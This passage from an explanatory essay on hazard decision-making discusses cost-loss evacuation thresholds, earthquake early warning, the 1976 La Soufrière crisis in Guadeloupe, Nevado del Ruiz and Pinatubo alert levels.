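The rule is harder to apply to earthquakes because their short-term probabilities are so low. In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) applied it to the swarm before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Their method, which they had presented in *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (2009), starts with a forecast based on earthquake clustering and adds information about local building types and the soil, which can amplify shaking. It then estimates the likely losses and compares them with the cost of evacuating.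 The swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake, but not enough to justify evacuating even vulnerable buildings. They concluded that evacuation is "rarely cost-effective" and that future measures should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, reached the opposite result with a different forecast. In the last week before the L'Aquila earthquake, each one-unit increase in magnitude made shocks only about 4.6 times rarer, instead of the usual ten. Over the five units from magnitude 1.3, the smallest size the catalogue recorded completely, to magnitude 6.3, the size of the main earthquake, this difference multiplies the expected number of large shocks by about 50. A forecast that accounted only for the increase in small earthquakes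 gave a daily probability of 0.01 percent just before the main one. Including the change in their relative sizes raised it to about 0.45 percent, above the threshold for a short-term evacuation.

Gulia and colleagues made this calculation in hindsight, for a circle centred on the known epicentre. In the quiet years before the swarm, the same forecast had varied by a factor of about ten. Someone would need to run it on many swarms that ended without a large earthquake to find out how often it would lead to needless evacuations. Even if the 0.45 percent was right, no such earthquake would follow about 221 of every 222 evacuations.

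The same arithmetic supports concentrating on weak buildings. Suppose a night away from home costs €100 a person (an invented figure) and a life is valued at the €800,000 from Vesuvius. Leaving is then worthwhile if the chance of dying at home that night is above 1 in 8,000. If the chance of the earthquake is 0.01 percent, nobody should leave, even from a house that would certainly collapse and kill them. If it is 0.45 percent, people should leave any building in which the earthquake would kill more than 1 in 36 occupants.

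### Objections to the rule

Many people dislike putting a price on a life. Marzocchi and Woo acknowledge this but argue that people already reveal a value through what they will pay to avoid danger. Any evacuation threshold also implies a value. If officials at Vesuvius refused to evacuate until the probability of an eruption reached 50 percent, they would, given the other inputs, be valuing a life at €160,000. Stating the value openly lets the public dispute it, and researchers can ask people directly what value they would set. In *Risk Attitudes to Catastrophic Events*, Barbieri, Mazzanti and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of Italians and estimated the value of a life in earthquakes from how much respondents would pay to reduce their risk of dying.

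The rule is harder to apply to irreversible losses, because it minimises average costs over many occasions and a city can be destroyed only once. Some safety regulators handle large disasters separately, by plotting how often accidents kill at least a given number of people and drawing a line that the risk must not cross. Marzocchi and Woo object that there is no clear basis for placing the line, and that consistent decisions require averaging some function of the number of deaths. If people regard 10,000 deaths in one disaster as more than 10,000 times as bad as one death, officials can choose a function that gives large disasters extra weight, which raises L and lowers the threshold. Officials can then keep using the rule, but they must also decide how much extra weight to give.

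An evacuation can also pass the test while ruining people who were never in much danger, because the rule compares only total costs and benefits. Marzocchi and Woo deal with part of this by dividing the population into groups. They value every life equally, but visitors lose little by going home, so officials can send them away at a lower probability than residents. Frail people are more likely to die in an eruption, so they should leave first. They also argue that giving evacuees food or a living allowance lowers the threshold, because evacuees then lose less. But if taxpayers fund the allowance, society as a whole still pays, so the threshold falls only if officials give evacuees' losses more weight than taxpayers', although sharing the burden may still be fairer.

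Scientists have interests of their own. A volcanologist who waits for near certainty avoids blame for a false alarm and, if the volcano erupts first, can say that the evidence was inconclusive. A 5 percent chance of a pyroclastic flow may seem low to that volcanologist and intolerable to someone who lives in its path. At Tungurahua in Ecuador in 1999, volcanologists preferred to give an early alert, which led to a temporary evacuation, even if it hurt their credibility. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, recommend setting the rules while the volcano is quiet. Others can then examine the scientific inputs before an emergency, and the scientists face less outside pressure during one. Officials would also have a record of their reasoning to show an inquiry after a false alarm.

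Once the probability has passed the threshold, officials may still want to wait for the next bulletin in case the danger is subsiding. Marzocchi and Woo weigh the two possible mistakes in their 2009 paper. If officials evacuate now and the probability then falls, they have paid C unnecessarily. If they wait and it rises, some people may not get out in time. By this reasoning they should evacuate at once if

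u > O × C ÷ L

Here u is the additional share of residents who would still be in the danger zone during the eruption if officials waited, and O is the odds that the probability of an eruption will fall rather than rise. With a threshold of 10 percent and even odds, officials should evacuate now if waiting would leave more than an additional 10 percent of residents in the zone. If the probability has been climbing steadily, so that a fall is only a quarter as likely as a rise, that figure drops to 2.5 percent. The formula is rough because it treats any fall as proof that the evacuation was unnecessary, even though a fall from 30 to 20 percent would leave the probability above the threshold. But around Naples, where blocked roads could trap people, Marzocchi and Woo would usually advise against waiting, especially for the sick and elderly.

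Officials may also have less time than they expect. The probability of an eruption rises gradually at some volcanoes but jumps in the last few days at others, so the same threshold can give very different lead times. Lead time affects E, the share of evacuees whom the evacuation would save. If an eruption would kill 15 percent of the people present and nine in ten residents can leave in time, E is 13.5 percent and the threshold is 7.4 percent. If only half can leave, E is 7.5 percent and the threshold rises to 13.3 percent. Taken alone, this would make officials more reluctant to order slow evacuations, even though those most need an early start. They can ease the conflict by arranging transport and moving frail people while the probability is still low.

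### Earthquake early warning

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and alert people before the strong shaking reaches them. Seismometers near the source pick up the first waves, which travel faster than the more damaging ones. A computer uses these readings to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, predicts the shaking at each place, and sends an alert wherever the predicted shaking exceeds a preset level.

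Simulations in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* suggest that an early warning system could have given strongly shaken areas up to 20 to 30 seconds' warning during the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. Conditions were worse for the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, because there were few seismometers near the source. According to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, ShakeAlert, the system for the US West Coast, took 15 seconds to produce its first estimate, which put the magnitude at only 5.6.

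No scientist or emergency manager can approve an alert in that time, so engineers have to choose the threshold in advance. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) examined an ideal system that knows every earthquake's final size and location immediately. Even that system would make mistakes, because shaking at a given place typically differs from the expected value by about a factor of two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20 percent of gravity, which is very strong shaking.

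| Chance of damaging shaking at which the system alerts | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 98 percent | 6 percent |
| 50 percent | 72 percent | 31 percent |
| 10 percent | 27 percent | 70 percent |

The system misses so many earthquakes because small ones are so common. Earthquakes one unit of magnitude smaller produce about half as much shaking at a given distance, but there are ten times as many of them. About one in six of these shakes the ground at least twice as hard as predicted. So for every earthquake with predicted shaking at the damage level, there are about ten with predicted shaking half as strong, and one or two of those ten do damage without an alert.

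Whether to accept more false alerts depends on what the user does in response. Minson and colleagues considered a user whose loss from damage is 100 times the loss from taking protective action, such as someone who only has to crouch under a desk. Alerting at a probability of 50 percent would reduce this user's losses by 28 percent, while alerting at 5 percent would reduce them by 80 percent, even though 79 percent of the alerts would be false. A printing firm that spends $200 to stop its presses and avoid $1,000 of damage has a threshold of 20 percent, and even perfect alerts could reduce its losses by no more than 80 percent. An emergency shutdown at a nuclear power plant costs more than $250 million, so early warning may not be worthwhile there.

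Minson, Meier and colleagues found in *The limits of earthquake early warning* (2018) that alerts for weaker expected shaking also tend to give people more time, which strengthens the case for a low public threshold. But the downsides of public alerts are less certain than those for the printing firm, because researchers are only beginning to understand how people respond to these alerts, according to *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019).

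Real systems can also issue an alert when there is no earthquake. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert falsely reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, and alerts went out through phone operating systems, an app and the federal emergency alert system. They reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a letter in which five members of Congress asked the US Geological Survey what safeguards the system had (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). The Survey quickly cancelled the alert. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED it was the first "through and through" false alert of this kind.

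ShakeAlert had relied on false readings from five seismometers. According to the preliminary findings in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three came from stations whose communications with the data centres had malfunctioned, one from a faulty seismometer, and one from an urban station that had picked up local noise. Readings from five stations would normally be strong evidence of an earthquake, but the three affected by the communications fault were not independent of one another. The software's safeguards against such signals also failed. USGS is now changing the software, but each additional check must be fast enough to leave people time to take cover.

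With ten minutes, a seismologist could have compared the readings with those from nearby stations, but if the earthquake had been real, people in Carson City would have needed the alert within seconds. At a volcano, officials often have hours or days to check the instruments and the estimate. But people also respond inconsistently to a probability. When Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate a hypothetical town, fewer chose evacuation when the eruption forecast gave the probability in words instead of numbers. Officials with enough time can guard against both faulty readings and inconsistent responses by fixing the threshold in advance and having scientists check the readings before anyone applies it.

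## Deciding when experts disagree

Officials need a probability before they can apply an action threshold. In Guadeloupe in 1976, they were given several conflicting ones. Within a few weeks, some scientists studying the volcano told them that people could safely go home, while others told them that everyone had to leave.

La Soufrière stands above Basse-Terre, the capital of Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean. By 1976, its known eruptions since Europeans settled there in 1635 had been phreatic: underground water flashed into steam and threw out old rock. In a magmatic eruption, fresh molten rock reaches the surface and can produce pyroclastic flows. La Soufrière's last major magmatic eruption was in about 1530. But on the neighbouring island of Martinique, Montagne Pelée had killed 28,000 people in 1902, after the authorities kept the population of Saint-Pierre in the town by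 force. Sabroux, a volcanologist who witnessed the 1976 crisis, writes in *L'affaire de la Soufrière* that the memory of this disaster weighed heavily on islanders and officials.

The Paris Institute of Earth Physics (IPGP) ran the local observatory with one physicist, an assistant, a mechanic and an attendant. Jobert, the institute's director until that summer, wrote in *Report on the Means Given at I.P.G.P. for Its Volcanological Mission* (1976) that he had asked for more staff every year and got one engineer in five years. The ministry opened three more posts in July 1976, after the crisis had begun. *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008) reports that scientists had no geological map of the volcano. Westercamp produced a map of the danger zones in July 1976, but warned in *Dynamismes éruptifs et zonation des risques volcaniques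 à la Soufrière de Guadeloupe* (1976) that such maps were fairly subjective given the knowledge of the time.

### From the first earthquakes to the evacuation

The observatory at La Soufrière volcano in Guadeloupe normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reports a swarm of 30 in July 1975 and 607 earthquakes in March 1976. Michel Feuillard, the observatory's physicist, warned the prefect in November 1975 that the unrest could lead to an eruption. The prefect, who represented the French state on the island, asked for an evacuation plan and published it in April 1976. In May the French president visited and asked for a zero-risk policy.

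On the morning of 8 July 1976, an explosion tore open a 400-metre fracture and ash darkened the area for 20 minutes. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. The prefect emptied the hospitals and the prison, but on 10 July he asked people to return to normal life. Haroun Tazieff, a well-known volcanologist who headed IPGP's volcanology service, arrived three days later and played down the danger. By 22 July nearly everyone was back. Tazieff then left for Ecuador, after suggesting that the prefect call in J. Tomblin, head of a seismic research unit in Trinidad, if activity increased again.

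On 10 August, Tomblin told the authorities that there was a 1 in 4 chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 1 in 2 chance of a large eruption, which makes 12.5 percent overall. Two days later, some scientists reported that 40 percent of the newest ash was fresh volcanic glass. Glass forms when molten rock cools quickly, so this suggested that new magma was close to the surface.

On 15 August, Feuillard, Tomblin and Robert Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee, told officials that the process was irreversible and that everyone had to leave the danger zone. About 33,600 people had left since 12 August. The prefect ordered the evacuation at 8:40 am. By 9 pm, all of the remaining 40,000 had left except about 2,000 who refused to go, and no one was injured.

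The strongest earthquake of the crisis came the next day, and the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. If he meant a large eruption, the odds of one had risen in six days from Tomblin's 1:7 to 9,999:1. By Bayes' rule, that shift would require new evidence about 70,000 times as likely before a large eruption as otherwise. More earthquakes and a disputed report of glass were far weaker evidence than that.

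### The quarrel

Tazieff had set out his reasons for optimism on 23 July in *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (Tazieff, 1976). He noted that La Soufrière had had no violent eruption in recorded history, and that similar earthquakes on other islands, such as Montserrat, had ended without an eruption. The explosion had lasted 20 minutes at most and had thrown out old rock. The dead plants beside the fracture showed that the gas had been no hotter than boiling water, and the water coming out of the fracture was becoming much less acidic. Even if the earthquakes marked the top of a rising column of magma, he thought the magma would need months, and more probably years, to get near the surface.

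He concluded that the chance of an eruption within several days was almost nil. If one did begin, he thought people would very probably have at least two days before its most violent phase. He therefore considered it safe to count on about a week of calm, and to extend that forecast daily as long as nothing changed. But he listed reasons for caution, including the continuing earthquakes and the sulphurous gas, and warned that a longer, stronger eruption would be much harder to interpret.

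The two days were the weakest part of his case. *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) reports that 5 of 16 historical eruptions at comparable volcanoes in the region produced pyroclastic flows, at least two of them within two days of the start. Feuillard and Allègre both took the more pessimistic side in 1976, so they had a stake in such cases. Even so, two early flows in 16 eruptions make it unsafe to wait for an eruption before telling people to leave.

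Tazieff returned on 29 August and contradicted Brousse. The following day he was on the summit with other scientists when the volcano exploded again. Falling blocks up to a metre across injured four of them, none seriously, according to contemporary reports in the Global Volcanism Program's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption*. On 31 August he said people could go back to work during the day. The same day, analysts reported that ash from the explosion was 85 percent glass from new magma. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States examined ash from the same explosion and found no fresh glass.

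By then Tazieff was also in dispute with his own director, Claude Allègre, a geochemist who had taken over IPGP on 8 August. On 6 September, three weeks into the evacuation, Allègre (1976) wrote to Tazieff proposing to abolish Tazieff's volcanology service, which he called skeletal, and to run the observatories himself temporarily. He described this as a reorganisation and said that Tazieff's frequent expeditions left him too little time for administration. Nine days later, Allègre and a colleague reported officially that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation. In late October IPGP's scientific board removed Tazieff from his post, and he resigned from the institute.

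The identification of fresh glass was a mistake. Allègre himself told the prefect on 20 September that the ash contained none, and later work traced the fragments to pumice from the eruption of 1530. The scientists had disagreed about several things, so this did not prove Tazieff right about everything.

| Question | Tazieff | Scientists who advised leaving | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had new magma reached the surface? | No, the ash was old rock | Yes, the ash contained fresh glass | No |
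| Was magma rising at depth? | If so, it was months or years away | Yes, and an eruption could be imminent | Probably, but it stalled |
| Would people have time to leave once an eruption began? | Very probably, at least two days | Perhaps not, since the worst could come first, as in 1902 | Not always, according to Feuillard and colleagues |

The middle answer is still disputed. Most researchers now think rising magma heated the water under the volcano and then stopped, which Feuillard and colleagues called a "still-born" magmatic eruption. Others think minerals sealed the rock and trapped the steam, without any change in the magma.

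### The committee and the return

At the end of September, Allègre put the seismologist Léon Steinmetz in charge of the scientific team. Steinmetz brought together groups that had been working on rival theories, and he publicly admitted errors, including some by IPGP itself. Sabroux believes this shortened the evacuation.

On 8 October the prefect asked the government in Paris for an international group of experts. Eight scientists, six of them from outside France, met in Paris from 15 to 18 November under the American geophysicist Frank Press. They concluded that the probability of a dangerous eruption was low, though this could change, and recommended better monitoring. They also endorsed the August evacuation, according to Hincks and colleagues. A few hours after the experts' report came out, the government announced that the last evacuees could go home on 1 December.

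Some residents did not want to return while ash was still falling. The steam explosions started again in January, and the last of the 26 came on 1 March 1977. No magmatic eruption followed, and nobody died.

Counts of the evacuees range from about 70,000 to 73,600. They stayed away for four to six months, according to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015), although the authorities began letting people back into some districts in September. The cost was about 60 percent of Guadeloupe's economic output for the year, or roughly 342 million US dollars at the time, not counting uninsured belongings and the animals that farmers left behind.

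### What the evidence supported

Hincks and colleagues later asked what a careful reading of the 1976 data would have shown. They built a Bayesian belief network, the kind of model that scientists also used at Santorini, with ten signals that observers could have had at the time:

- the number of earthquakes, the number that people felt, and the overall level of seismic activity
- earthquakes at shallow depths, and continuous tremor
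- two kinds of measurement of ground tilt
- steam and gas vents, and sulphur dioxide
- fresh glass in the ash

Past eruptions were too few to show how often each signal appears when magma is rising and when it is not. So in November 2007, seven volcanologists spent two days estimating these probabilities. They discussed the questions together, then separately gave low, middle and high estimates for each of 62 quantities. The organisers gave all seven experts' answers equal weight, because the group was too small and its specialisms too varied for weights based on test questions.

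For 31 August 1976, the network gave a mean probability of about 0.5 that no eruption would follow within three months, and about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption or a blast. Anyone who confidently predicted either outcome on those odds should expect to be wrong about half the time. The estimates were also very uncertain. *Using Bayesian Belief Networks and event trees for volcanic hazard assessment* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2013) reports a range 0.8 wide for "no eruption", so the experts' uncertainty allowed for almost any value.

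The 40 percent estimate undermines the prefect's 1 in 10,000 more than Tazieff's "almost nil", which covered only several days. A 40 percent risk spread evenly over three months is about 4 percent a week, so Tazieff could have been roughly right that the next week would probably be quiet. But 4 percent is far from nil when more than 70,000 people live below the volcano, and repeating his reassurance about the coming week every day would have kept them there for all three months.

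The figures call for some caution because the seven experts knew how the crisis had ended and included the researchers who ran the study. One of these researchers had worked in Guadeloupe in 1976, and another had directed its observatory. The researchers admit that some of the probabilities may be too high, particularly for a blast. The network also treated the glass as real, because observers in August believed it was. Without the glass, the estimate would have been lower, although the median had already reached 0.3 in July, before anyone reported glass. The eruption turned out to be purely phreatic, but the network gave that outcome a probability of only about 0.1, partly because it didn't include the explosions that had already occurred. The study is better evidence that confidence was unjustified than that the risk was exactly 40 percent.

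The experts still disagreed in 2007, after thirty more years of research. Four thought shallow earthquakes were very likely if deep magma disturbed the volcano's hot water without rising, and three thought this much less likely. Shallow earthquakes were the most informative signal in the network, but if they are common when magma is not rising, they are weak evidence that an eruption is coming.

### A mistake, or a reasonable precaution?

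Sabroux argues that the long evacuation was a mistake and became more and more obviously useless. He relies partly on an investigation by the journalist Martine Barrère, published in the magazine *La Recherche* in January 1977. She found that scientists had hidden data and had published unchecked results, which they then stood by. He also sees political motives, since some officials wanted to move the administration from Basse-Terre to Pointe-à-Pitre, the island's commercial centre, and a long evacuation helped them. Komorowski and colleagues confirm that a policy to move the banana port there already existed and that the evacuation reinforced it. Many people in Guadeloupe still believe that the authorities exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

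Hincks and colleagues argue that the decision was rational given what anybody knew in August. Even Tomblin's estimate of 12.5 percent, made before the report of glass, was above the 10 percent threshold that other researchers later calculated for Vesuvius, although costs and dangers differ between the two places.

Both views can be partly right, because each is strongest for a different period. Earthquakes increased rapidly in August, with 5,989 that month, and three of the main advisers agreed that people should leave. By late September the glass no longer counted as evidence, and a report by the French atomic energy commission had found no sign of new magmatic gas. The case for keeping people away had weakened, but the evacuation lasted another two months. Political motives could help explain that delay, but they do not show that the order of 15 August was wrong, because officials with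 such motives could also have had good reasons to evacuate.

An evacuation can be the right decision even if no eruption follows. If the probability of an eruption is 12.5 percent each time, seven out of eight evacuations will be unnecessary on average, but officials whose threshold is 10 percent should still order all eight. People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. An official who judges evacuations this way will conclude from seven unnecessary ones that evacuating is foolish, and may then fail to order the one that is needed.

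It is fairer to ask what the officials knew, what they could have found out in time, and whether they changed course when the evidence changed. The August decision holds up well given what they knew, but less well given what they could have found out, because the glass influenced the crisis so much and a second laboratory could have checked it. Even if the check had taken a week and the prefect had rightly refused to wait for it, he would have had much better advice by the end of August. The officials' response to changing evidence in the autumn holds up worst.

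### Nevado del Ruiz

In Colombia nine years later, officials made the opposite choice. Earthquakes began under Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, in November 1984. The main danger was lahars, mudflows that melting ice can send down the river valleys. In 1845, one had killed about 1,000 people in a valley below the volcano. Scientists drew up a hazard map, one of the first in the country, but it was widely ignored, according to Scientific American's *November 13, 1985*.

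For months, government institutions doubted the warnings. They began to prepare seriously only after a phreatic eruption on 11 September 1985, and nobody had ordered an evacuation when the volcano erupted on 13 November. The eruption was fairly small and melted perhaps a tenth of the ice. The lahars came down the mountain at 30 kilometres an hour, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, and buried the town of Armero, killing more than 20,000 people.

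Ash fell on Armero before the disaster. One resident recalls in PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* that she went to church to ask what to do, and the priest told her to enjoy the beautiful show. According to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano*, scientists had documented the danger well and made extensive efforts to explain it, yet it caught most people unaware. Falling ash is a kind of warning, but people can't tell from it which way to go or how soon to leave.

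*The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) traces the year before the eruption step by step. The geologist Barry Voight called the catastrophe a "calculated risk" and concluded that the government had acted responsibly on the whole but was unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Scientists had foreseen the danger correctly, but they could not give officials a precise warning at the last minute. Officials who would accept neither an early evacuation nor a false alarm were therefore relying on a warning that nobody could give.

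By the standard applied to Guadeloupe, the number of deaths does not by itself prove that officials decided badly. Voight's criticism is convincing because it concerns what they could have known and done beforehand. A map already showed the threatened towns. After many small delays over the previous year, officials were due to review and improve Armero's emergency plan two days after the eruption. A drill or a siren would have cost far less than an evacuation.

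Under the cost-loss rule, an evacuation that could save most of a town is worth ordering even when disaster is unlikely. But no disaster follows most evacuations ordered on that basis, and a government that expects public anger after each false alarm may see waiting as the safer choice.

### Handling disagreement

The prefect of Guadeloupe had too many advisers and no agreed way to combine their advice. Brousse headed the government's committee, and Feuillard ran the observatory. The authorities had asked Tazieff to come, and the prefect had invited Tomblin. Newspapers printed their contradictory statements side by side. A daily scientific bulletin did not begin until about a week after the evacuation, according to *Storm nears island* (The Press, 1976).

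A single channel for advice would have helped, with every team sending its data to one group that gives officials a written assessment at fixed times and answers the press. But whoever controls the channel can use it to shut out opponents. If Allègre had controlled it in September 1976, the prefect might have heard only that the evidence ruled out optimism. Some of Allègre's supporters responded to Barrère's article with a similar aim. The president of the French Geological Society wrote to 26 colleagues asking each to send the magazine a different complaint, and offered to collect and adjust the letters first. Only three letters arrived, and the magazine published them together with his request.

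For this reason, a single channel should always include the minority's view, in writing and under the dissenters' names. A useful dissent gives a probability over a stated period, the reasons for it, and the observation that would change the dissenter's mind. Tazieff's July report came close, with numbered reasons that others could check, but it put no figure on "almost nil". If the authorities had asked both sides for such a statement in August, they would have seen that the experts disagreed partly about whether the ash contained glass, which they could have checked with a microscope. Instead, according to Sabroux, nobody seriously debated the quality of the measurements or what they meant.

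Written statements also separate scientific disagreement from disagreement about acceptable risk, which is for officials and the public to settle.

Structured elicitation turns the remaining scientific disagreement into numbers. In an emergency it can take about two hours, including the test questions and the calculations. Scientists used it many times during the eruption on Montserrat in 1995 and 1996. The experts answer individually, so a forceful colleague has less influence on them. Hincks and colleagues stress that the aim is to make sure everyone has heard the same arguments, and that nobody should force a consensus. If two schools of thought remain, officials should see both.

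Officials can then check whether the disagreement affects their decision. Suppose the threshold for evacuating is 10 percent, and one group of scientists gives a probability of 15 percent and another 60. Both figures call for an evacuation, so officials need not decide who is right. If the groups instead give 1 percent and 50 percent, the decision depends on how much officials trust each group. An official who trusts them equally should use the average, about 25 percent, and evacuate. Waiting would be justified only if the official were more than 80 percent sure that the group giving 1 percent was right. Disagreement among experts is therefore often a poor reason for delay.

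In an experiment by Dieckmann and colleagues, which Hincks and colleagues describe, people who looked back at intelligence forecasts tended to blame the forecasters less, and to find them more credible, when the forecasts had given a range instead of a single figure. Officials who fear that a wide range of estimates makes the advice look weak may therefore be mistaken, though nobody has shown that the finding applies to volcanoes.

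Elicitation cannot correct an error that all the experts share. If seven scientists had met on 13 August and all believed the report of glass, their combined estimate would have been too high, however carefully the organisers collected it. To correct such an error, someone outside the group has to re-examine the samples. In 1976 the Los Alamos results provided this outside check on the ash, and the November committee provided one on the crisis as a whole. The committee's members had no part in the quarrel, so both sides could accept their verdict without conceding to the other.

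The committee's task was easier than the prefect's had been in August, because the volcano had become much quieter. But it met late, more than five weeks after the prefect's request, while tens of thousands of people were waiting to go home. An outside group could not have advised him on the morning of 15 August, when he had hours to decide. But if the government had chosen the members before the crisis, they could have met by the end of that month, when the scientists on the island were giving opposite accounts of the same ash.

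## Building a ladder of alert levels and responses

Each protective measure has its own action threshold, so officials could end up debating the measures one by one during a crisis. To avoid this, many countries use a ladder of alert levels. Hospitals, schools and the army plan in advance what they will do at each level, and scientists or officials announce which level applies.

Volcanologists drew up one of the first ladders in the early 1980s, during the unrest at Rabaul. Another followed in Alaska after a Boeing 747 flew into ash from the Redoubt volcano in December 1989 and lost power in all four engines. The plane dropped 4 kilometres before the crew restarted them, 1 kilometre above the nearby peaks. The head of the Alaska Volcano Observatory then proposed a four-colour code for airlines. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) quotes an email describing how specialists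 in earthquakes, ash and mudflows expanded the code into a six-by-six grid at the next staff meeting. The observatory afterwards went back to four colours, which airlines around the world now use.

### What an alert level contains

The ladders of 11 countries have much in common, according to Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*. A level usually has a number or a colour, and may also include:

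- the signs observed, such as earthquakes, swelling ground or gas
- a one-line summary of the state of the volcano
- a time scale, such as days or weeks, for a possible eruption
- a recommended action, such as an exclusion zone or an evacuation

The main design choice is whether to include the last item. In the United States and New Zealand, the levels describe only the volcano, and emergency managers decide what to do. *Challenges and Benefits of Standardising Early Warning Systems* (Potter, Scott and colleagues, 2017) explains that New Zealand kept this approach when it revised its ladder in 2014 because its scientists were most confident describing what a volcano was doing. They also left out forecasts. If level 2 had included the words "eruption expected within the next two weeks", they could not have used it for a very restless volcano unless they expected an eruption that soon. Forecasts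 go into a separate bulletin for each volcano.

The drawback is that the same level can require very different responses. New Zealand assigns level 3 to a minor eruption, whether on uninhabited Macauley Island or in the middle of Auckland.

Japan ties each of its five volcanic alert levels to a protective action. At level 2 people must keep away from the crater, at level 3 they must keep away from the whole volcano, and at level 5 residents must evacuate. People therefore don't have to work out what a level means for them, but they may assume a low level means they are safe. Mount Ontake was at level 1, then officially labelled "normal", when it erupted in 2014 and killed about 60 hikers.

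When an alert level implies an evacuation, scientists may keep it low for reasons unrelated to the volcano's activity. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, ash columns reached 7 to 10 kilometres, but the authorities kept the alert below the highest level because few people on the ground were in danger. They raised it to the highest level only when a lava dome near the summit was likely to collapse. Mexico uses two ladders for Popocatépetl, with seven levels for emergency managers and three colours for the public.

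### Pinatubo, 1991

Pinatubo, in the Philippines, had been quiet for about 500 years, and many people living around it did not know it was a volcano. After steam explosions on 2 April 1991, the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) advised everyone within 10 kilometres to leave, and about 5,000 people did, most of them indigenous Aetas. American volcanologists joined the institute's team later that month. Nobody had monitored the volcano before, so the team had no record of its normal activity or of the signs before earlier eruptions. They concluded that they could not promise to predict an eruption, and on 13 May they introduced a ladder of alert levels instead. The table is based on *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues.

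| Level | Signs | Stated meaning | Start date and evacuation radius in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | Quiet | No eruption in the foreseeable future | |
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | No eruption imminent | |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Magma is probably rising and could eventually erupt | 13 May: 10 km |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest, with faster ground movement and more gas | Eruption possible within two weeks if the trend continues | 5 June: 10 km |
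| 4 | Intense unrest, with continuous tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June: 20 km on the west side |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress | 9 June: 20 km on all sides; 14 June: 30 km; 15 June: 40 km |

After activity decreased, the team had to wait a week before lowering the alert from level 4 to 3, and 72 hours before lowering it from 3 to 2, because some volcanoes go quiet just before they erupt.

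The team used "possible" to mean that they could no longer rule out an eruption within the stated time. Journalists and residents took it as a prediction. When 24 hours passed at level 4 without an explosion, the media complained that the scientists were wrong. One military commander thought he had 24 hours to evacuate Clark Air Base, a large American base beside the volcano. But officials who missed these subtleties still understood that level 4 was more serious than level 3, and they sped up their planning each time the level rose. The base's hospital patients left first, and another 14,500 people followed on 10 June.

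On 17 May the scientists had also shown the base commanders an event tree that put the chance of pyroclastic flows reaching Clark in the following months at about 3 percent. The scientists warned that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but the commanders considered even 3 percent unacceptable. Most other officials got only the alert levels, a hazard map and a film of what eruptions do to towns.

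The team raised the alert to level 5 on 9 June because observers reported a pyroclastic flow. They had mistaken a ground-hugging ash cloud for one, but the higher level persuaded more people to leave. Large explosions began on 12 June. The main eruption, one of the largest of the century, came on 15 June, and its pyroclastic flows covered almost exactly the area on the hazard map. More than 60,000 people had left by then, and Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that over 20,000 of them would otherwise certainly have died.

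Between 200 and 300 people died. About 180 of them died when roofs collapsed under ash that rain from a typhoon had made much heavier. The ladder tracked how soon an eruption might come, so it gave people far from the volcano no reason to clear their roofs. The scientists had also presented ash as more of a nuisance than a danger.

The warnings were only just early enough. On 3 June the scientists discussed moving to level 3, but decided to wait because the volcano had been "teasing" them for weeks. Six days later they were at level 5. Officials had planned to test the warning network on 8 June, but real events came before they could run it. Afterwards the scientists wrote that they should have worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up the evacuation plans.

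PHIVOLCS staff later interviewed 234 people who had lived in the danger zones. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues report in *People's Response to Eruption Warning* that 86 percent had received an evacuation order, but about 30 percent of these got it at least two days late. The alert rose from level 3 to level 4 in two days, so an order could be out of date when it arrived. All but five of the 234 eventually left. The survey could include only survivors, and some of them left only after seeing the explosions. The alert levels were therefore only one reason people left, along with the hazard map, the film and the eruption itself.

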